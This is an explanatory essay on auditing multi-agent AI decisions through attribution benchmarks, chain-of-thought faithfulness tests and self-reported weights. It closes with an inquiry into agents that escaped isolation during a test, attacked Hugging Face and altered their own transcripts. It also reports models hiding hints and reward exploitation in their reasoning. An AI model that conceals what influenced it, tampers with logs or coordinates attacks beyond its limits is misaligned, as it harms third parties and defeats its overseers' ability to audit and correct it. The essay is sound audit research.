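| Classifier that reads a model's internal values | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
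| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

GPT-4.1 ties with the word classifier only because two thirds of the errors are planted. If half were planted, GPT-4.1 would lead the word classifier by 51% to 43%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro would overtake the other classifier for first place. Planting may not explain the whole difference, because all the failures in coding tasks were planted and most of the natural failures came from another kind of task.

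So the best of these results for natural failures are 54.5% on AFTraj and, with the help of reruns, 33.3% on TraceElephant. Both are well above Who&When's 14.2%, although the runs and the judges differ. (None of these judges is among the strongest models available now.)

The scoring rule can also make a judge look better than it is. In the Aegis benchmark, a judge has to name all the faulty agents in a conversation, and it gets partial credit for lists that also include agents that weren't at fault. Naming every agent scores 49.2%, and GPT-4.1 scores 50.0%. When Xu and Gao required the exact list, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and naming every agent scored 1.5%. A bank would want the stricter score, since it has to investigate each agent the judge names.

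### What experts agree on

Most of these tests treat human judgement as the right answer, so the scores depend on how well people agree. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than random labels would. In TraceElephant's first round of labelling, alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, which means the annotators disagreed about the step a little over a third as much as random labels would. These figures are hard to interpret because TraceElephant says its three expert annotators divided the runs among themselves but doesn't say how many runs more than one person labelled.

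Agreement can be much higher. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the critical step in 486 failed runs. Their agreement, measured by a similar statistic called Fleiss' kappa, was 0.91 for one set of tasks, where runs averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for coding tasks, where runs averaged 120. *Verifying the Verifiers* sorts software failures by cause instead of finding a step. Human agreement there reached 0.929, and a judge that could run code and tests reached 0.833.

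*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that disagreement about what caused a failure is normal and that a test should allow for it. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, has 289 failed runs. Three experts independently marked every step they considered a cause of failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. All three experts marked 16.2% of the flagged steps, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

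Models taking this test rank the steps instead of naming one, and a ranking scores highest when the steps that most experts marked are at the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1 on the longer runs, where a random ranking scored 0.13, and 0.79 on the shorter runs, where a random ranking scored 0.31. According to In and colleagues, earlier low scores reflected the assumption of a single right answer, not a lack of ability in the models.

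The results don't establish that the experts disagreed about the main error, because they could mark as many steps as they liked and may have differed only on minor errors. If all three marked step 4 and each also marked a different second step, there would be four flagged steps. Three of those four, or 75%, would have a mark from only one expert, even though all three agreed on step 4.

MP-Bench also changed the runs, the models and the scoring at once, so any of these changes could explain the improvement. A fairer test would score the same answers to the same runs with both scoring methods. TraceElephant kept the assumption of a single answer and gained 13 points from fuller logs. Under the same assumption, GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of ALFAgent's planted errors. Missing information and the choice of test cases matter too.

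The single-answer assumption probably lowers some scores. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in *Who&When Pro* have several acceptable answers, even though the researchers know which error they planted. Qi and colleagues criticise most existing methods for assuming that each failure has one cause.

More fundamentally, the experts' labels don't show what caused a failure. In and colleagues describe a run in which one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and another thinks they can start by writing code. The two blame different steps because they have different ideas of good practice. Experts can also agree on the wrong cause. All three might blame C's misreading of the payslip even if A would have given 40 at any income.

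### Repairing the blamed step

If a step caused a failure, correcting it should improve the result. *DoVer* (2025) builds a debugging method on this idea. The method identifies a step or agent that may have caused the failure, edits a message to correct the suspected error, reruns the system, and checks whether it succeeds or makes more progress than in the original run.

A successful repair shows that the edit was enough to fix the run. As with AgenTracer's corrections, the run could have succeeded by luck, or the edit could have helped at a step that wasn't at fault.

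A step may also have contributed to a wrong decision even if correcting that step alone doesn't fix the decision. Suppose C misread the payslip and the credit file also listed a missed repayment by mistake. Correcting one error raises A's mark from 40 to 48, and correcting both raises it to 56.

| What the auditor corrects | A's mark | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 52 | Refuse |
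| The payslip figure | 48 | 56 | Refuse |
| The credit file | 48 | 56 | Refuse |
| Both | 56 | 60 | Lend |

An auditor who tested one repair at a time would conclude that neither error caused the loan denial. Neither error is decisive under Who&When's definition, even though the two together caused the denial.

TraceElephant uses a shorter version of the repair check. An agent picks up to three steps it suspects are faulty, changes the system's input at each one to avoid the suspected mistake, and checks whether the next three steps improve. It doesn't run the task to the end, because Chen, Wang and colleagues found that many failures stem from the system's design, which a single correction may not overcome. The check can therefore show that behaviour improved over those three steps, but not that the team would have succeeded. It raised accuracy at identifying the faulty step from 30.3% to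 33.3%, or six or seven more correct answers out of 220.

### Which checks a bank can run

Some of these checks work on a disputed refusal, while others need a test copy of the system or a laboratory.

| Check | On a real refusal | In a test copy or laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting new removals | Yes, while the original models and data are still available | Yes |
| Repairing the blamed step | Yes, if somebody can say what the agent should have done | Yes |
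| Comparing methods | Yes, but agreement proves little | Yes, including comparison with exact values for small teams |
| Asking experts | Yes | Yes |
| Planting a cause | No | Yes, with invented applications |
| Scrambling the model | Only by replaying the case with a stand-in for an agent | Yes, with a model the bank hosts itself |

In a test copy, the bank could blur 100 invented payslips and see how often its method traces the resulting refusals to C. Planting errors in real applications would harm customers and still wouldn't reveal the cause of an earlier refusal. The bank should also test cases in which C misreads the payslip but A would have refused anyway, because a method that attributes every refusal to C would do well on the blurred payslips alone. Xu and Gao's results suggest checking that the blurred cases don't leave some other trace in the log, such as an extra retry, that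 reveals the answer.

Expert review is possible but slow. MP-Bench's experts each spent about 31 minutes on a run of around 33 steps, so having three of them review 100 such refusals would take about 155 hours. Language-model judges take less expert time, and In et al. found that combining judges from different model families matched the experts better than asking one model repeatedly. A panel of judges is therefore useful for choosing which refusals to examine first.

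Banks also lack the known correct answers that make laboratory tests easier. TraceElephant's best judge found the right agent in 66.7% of runs when it was given the correct answer to the task, and in 60.6% when it wasn't. It found the right step in 33.3% and 27.6% of runs, respectively. A lender can check a payslip figure against the original document, but it may never find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan.

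A good record in the test copy is a reason to trust a method in general, but the method may still be wrong about a particular applicant. For a disputed refusal, the bank has to predict the effects of new removals in that case and then run them.

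## Whether the records can be trusted

The cheapest way to find out why A gave a mark of 40 is to read what A wrote. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text often reads like a ready-made list of decision factors. But A's reasoning could mention only missed repayments when the income figure made the difference. Researchers call reasoning *faithful* if it matches what in fact produced the answer. They can test for this by planting an influence themselves:

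1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different, wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

If the hint changes 20 answers and the model acknowledges it in five of those cases, the faithfulness rate is 25%. A bank could run the same test by adding "a senior underwriter would give this applicant 40" to invented applications.

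Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) added six kinds of hint to two sets of exam questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more honest. In a further experiment, models learned in training to exploit hints for reward and acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

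Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models' faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Those rates come from one judge, Claude Sonnet 4. A different method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other judges, often gave very different results for the same text.

| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three judges |
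|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Models acknowledged the professor's opinion more often than any other hint when measured by keyword search, but only one hint ranked lower when Claude Sonnet 4 judged the reasoning. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. DeepSeek-R1's rate was also 74.8% in this study, compared with the 39% reported earlier. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A bank therefore can't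 rely on a published figure for how honest a model's reasoning is, and would have to run the test on its own kind of case.

A log would also have to include the models' working notes, because one that kept only their final answers would lose most acknowledgements of the hint. In a rougher count based on keywords alone, about 87.5% of the working notes mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

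### When a model has to write out its working

Emmons and others argued in 2025 that the test is unrepresentative because a hint such as "the answer is B" takes no effort to follow. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each token, so on a harder problem it has to write down intermediate results and build on them. Leaving one out would make the answer harder to reach. By this argument, A could become stricter because C's message sounded suspicious and not mention it, but it would struggle to combine the repayments on six existing loans without writing down some of the work.

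Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested this claim on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The simple hint stated a wrong answer in a tag next to the question. The complex hint gave a rule that the model had to work out, such as a sum in modular arithmetic, to learn which answer it pointed to. Their measure allows for models that would have chosen the hinted answer anyway:

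unfaithfulness = share of questions where the model follows the hint without mentioning it − share where it picks that answer with no hint

For simple hints, this ranged from 0.03 for two of the models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models, and the largest remaining value was 0.17, for a model given a different type of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but it almost always disclosed this.

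This is good evidence that the pattern isn't confined to the Gemini models Emmons and others had tested, but weaker evidence for the explanation. A model that ignores a complex hint may have been unable to decode it, or may have decided against using it once it had to write out the decoding, and Dhoot and colleagues can't tell which. They also found that models often wrote out their working for hints they could have decoded silently. That helps auditors, but further training could remove this openness if it is a habit and not a necessity.

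In one family of models, OLMo-3, the habit changed over successive stages of training. After the first stage, in which the model imitated examples, it followed simple hints most often but was also most open about doing so. In many transcripts it worked out the right answer, noted the conflict with the hint, and described deferring to the hint. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between answers, it followed hints less often but concealed them more, arguing for the hinted answer as if it had reached it independently. An auditor who tracked only the number of changed answers would have seen that number fall and missed the increase in concealment.

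The 2025 paper *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to the test itself. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because reasoning always leaves things out and an incomplete account isn't necessarily false. It also points out that a model may mention a hint only when it checks its answer at the end, in which case the mention proves little about influence. Both points seem right to me, but they don't help an applicant much. If the underwriter's comment moved A from 56 to 40, an account that gives only the missed repayments can be entirely true and still leave out the comment's effect, which the applicant could have contested.

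### Asking a model for its weights

An auditor could instead ask A how much weight it gives to factors such as income and missed repayments. To find out whether models report these weights accurately, researchers need a model for which they can measure the real weight it gives each factor.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created that situation by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 fictional customers. One customer, Macbeth, was buying a flat, and each flat had five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, and the customer always preferred the option with the higher weighted sum.

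The models were trained on 50 choices per customer but never shown the weights behind those choices. Afterwards, the researchers used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it was applying, then asked it in separate conversations to state them. The stated and measured weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense can't explain these correlations, because the weights were random and the models' statements before this training had almost no correlation with them.

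A correlation of about 0.5 is impressive as science but poor as an audit record. The invented weights below have a correlation of 0.53.

| Factor | Weight measured from choices | Weight the model states |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +80 | +30 |
| Time in current job | +40 | +60 |
| Size of the loan | 0 | −70 |
| Number of credit cards | −40 | +30 |
| Missed repayments | −80 | −50 |

The model's largest stated weight is for a factor that has no effect, and its stated direction for credit cards is wrong. A refusal letter based on the right-hand column could advise the applicant to ask for a smaller loan, which would not change the decision.

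Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct statements for half of the customers and tested them on the other half, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest figure they cite for people is about 0.80. The training also improved the models' statements about preferences that nobody had trained into them, raising the correlation for GPT-4o from 0.46 to 0.71. But a bank would have to measure the true weights before it could write the training examples.

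A model that decides well may still describe its decisions badly. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) ran the same kind of test on open models and measured both abilities during training. Early on, a model with 32 billion parameters made choices that matched the intended weights with a correlation of 0.82, but its statements matched its choices with a correlation of only 0.25. Later the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe itself. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but the correlation between their statements and their choices ended up negative.

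Atkinson and colleagues then tried to identify the accurate models without checking their statements. They compared which internal components mattered when a model made choices and when it described its weights. The overlap averaged 0.34 in accurate models and 0.08 in inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means identical patterns. This supports the idea that accurate statements draw on the same stored preferences as the choices do. An auditor would need access to the model's internals to make this comparison, and the difference in overlap has so far been shown only for simple preferences that researchers trained into the models.

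Even accurate weights may not show how a disputed decision was made. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that models in experiments like Plunkett's may be reporting stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing a decision as they make it. A could correctly report the weight it usually gives income without detecting whether C's €2,300 affected this particular mark. There is little evidence that models can monitor themselves in that way. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open models whether their own computation had just been altered, and none answered better than chance across 78,000 measurements.

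In the one direct test on loans, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) had three small models predict whether borrowers on the lending site LendingClub would repay. They asked each model whether a factor helped or hurt, then compared the answer with SHAP values. The two often agreed. But Gemma-2-9B described high debt relative to income as bad for repayment, while its SHAP values for high debt were positive. The model's statement may be false, or the mismatch may reflect a limit of SHAP, since the sign of an attribution doesn't reliably show which way the output would move if the factor changed. Raising the debt figure and running the model again would have shown which.

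### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

Logs also record actions, whether or not an agent discloses them. A large incident at OpenAI in July 2026 tested how much investigators can learn from such records. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. Roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

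They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning, which is better evidence than most auditors could expect. To measure how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but many transcripts had small gaps, so the collection held only a bit over 90% of that activity. A sample of 100 leaves some doubt about the second figure. If 92 of the messages had turned up, for example, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 96%.

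Agents had also altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but acknowledge that a successful alteration might be invisible by design. Their automated search missed some cases they knew about, so 7% is probably too low. They saw agents try to edit or delete messages on the board itself, but never saw one succeed.

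The missing and altered entries may have been a smaller problem than reading the rest. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. They call these AI readers "often-unreliable". One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One reader's summary didn't make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive, and a second reader reviewing it suggested that the first had overstated the concern.

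Other research suggests that this bias is common among AI judges. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour drift towards that model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples don't. Using several judges doesn't remove a bias that they share. Irrelevant labels can also affect AI judges' verdicts. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), swapping labels that dated one answer to 2025 and the other to 1950 shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 30% on a set of factual questions.

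The readers in the OpenAI inquiry had a further conflict of interest, loosely speaking, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues did not notice their readers lying but aren't confident they would have caught it.

### How much did one coordinator matter?

About ten hours after the board started, an agent joined that became one of its main organisers. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The share was closer to 20% at first and about 5% two days later. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 runs chosen at random, nine had received an assignment that came from this agent, directly or through other agents.

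The 10% and 30% figures measure *reach*, meaning how many agents the coordinator's assignments got to. They are not influence weights. The second figure is also imprecise, since with nine out of 30, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. Even perfect records of all 30 runs would fit any of the following.

| What would have happened without the coordinator | Runs out of 30 that it changed |
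|---|---|
| The nine agents would have done the same work anyway | 0 |
| Another organiser would have given eight of them the same work | 1 |
| All nine would have done something else | 9 |
| All nine would have done something else, and so would ten others that had only read its plans | 19 |

The inquiry contains some evidence for each possibility. Many agents were already working on the same projects before the coordinator began to assign them, and other large organisers became more active as the coordinator became less active. But agents also learned from messages that weren't assignments. When one agent made a discovery about Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed it, hundreds of agents changed what they were doing within hours, and a count of assignments would leave out that discovery's influence.

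Reach also doesn't divide into shares, because a run can receive work that traces back to three organisers, and each of them could claim it. If four organisers each reached 30% of the runs, their percentages would add up to 120%.

The records don't show how the other agents would have behaved without the main organisers of the attack. All the organisers' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. But many other agents' runs ended at about the same time, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and the agents had found little that was useful to them. Either of these could have contributed to the drop.

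Wijk and colleagues are mostly careful about this. They call the agent a key coordinator, which the counts support, but don't claim that the attack depended on it. They think the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, but add that it is hard to be sure without further experiments.

### What better records would settle

People who favour logs can fairly reply that these were bad conditions. Nobody had designed the message board as evidence, and the agents could access some of the software that recorded their actions. A bank can do better by denying agents access to its recording software and using hash chains to expose later edits.

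Comparing two independent records can also reveal gaps in each, as tracing the 100 messages did. Suppose the bank's message software recorded 900 messages last week, the agents' saved contexts contain 800, and 720 appear in both. The software recorded 720 of the 800 messages in the contexts, or 90%. If it recorded 90% of all messages, there were 900 / 0.9, or 1,000, in total. The two records together hold 900 + 800 − 720 = 980 different messages, so about 20 are missing from both.

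This works only if a message missing from one record is no more likely than usual to be missing from the other. The OpenAI inquiry shows how this condition can fail. OpenAI found most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the main board, so an agent that communicated only through other channels would have been absent from both collections. Tracing messages from the board to the transcripts can't detect such an agent. Based on OpenAI's estimate and their own searches of the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues believe that the other channels carried a small minority of the messages.

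Secure records don't make an agent's explanations more faithful. But if A leaves the underwriter's comment out of its reasoning, the saved context would still show that A had received it, and the bank could rerun A without the comment to see whether its decision changes.

The same test could have narrowed down the coordinator's influence. Investigators could have restored a sample of agents to the moment before they received an assignment, deleted the assignment, and let each agent continue for a few steps with simulated tools. That would have shown how often an assignment changed what an agent did next, though not what 1,200 agents would have done without the coordinator. But about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators couldn't query, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.
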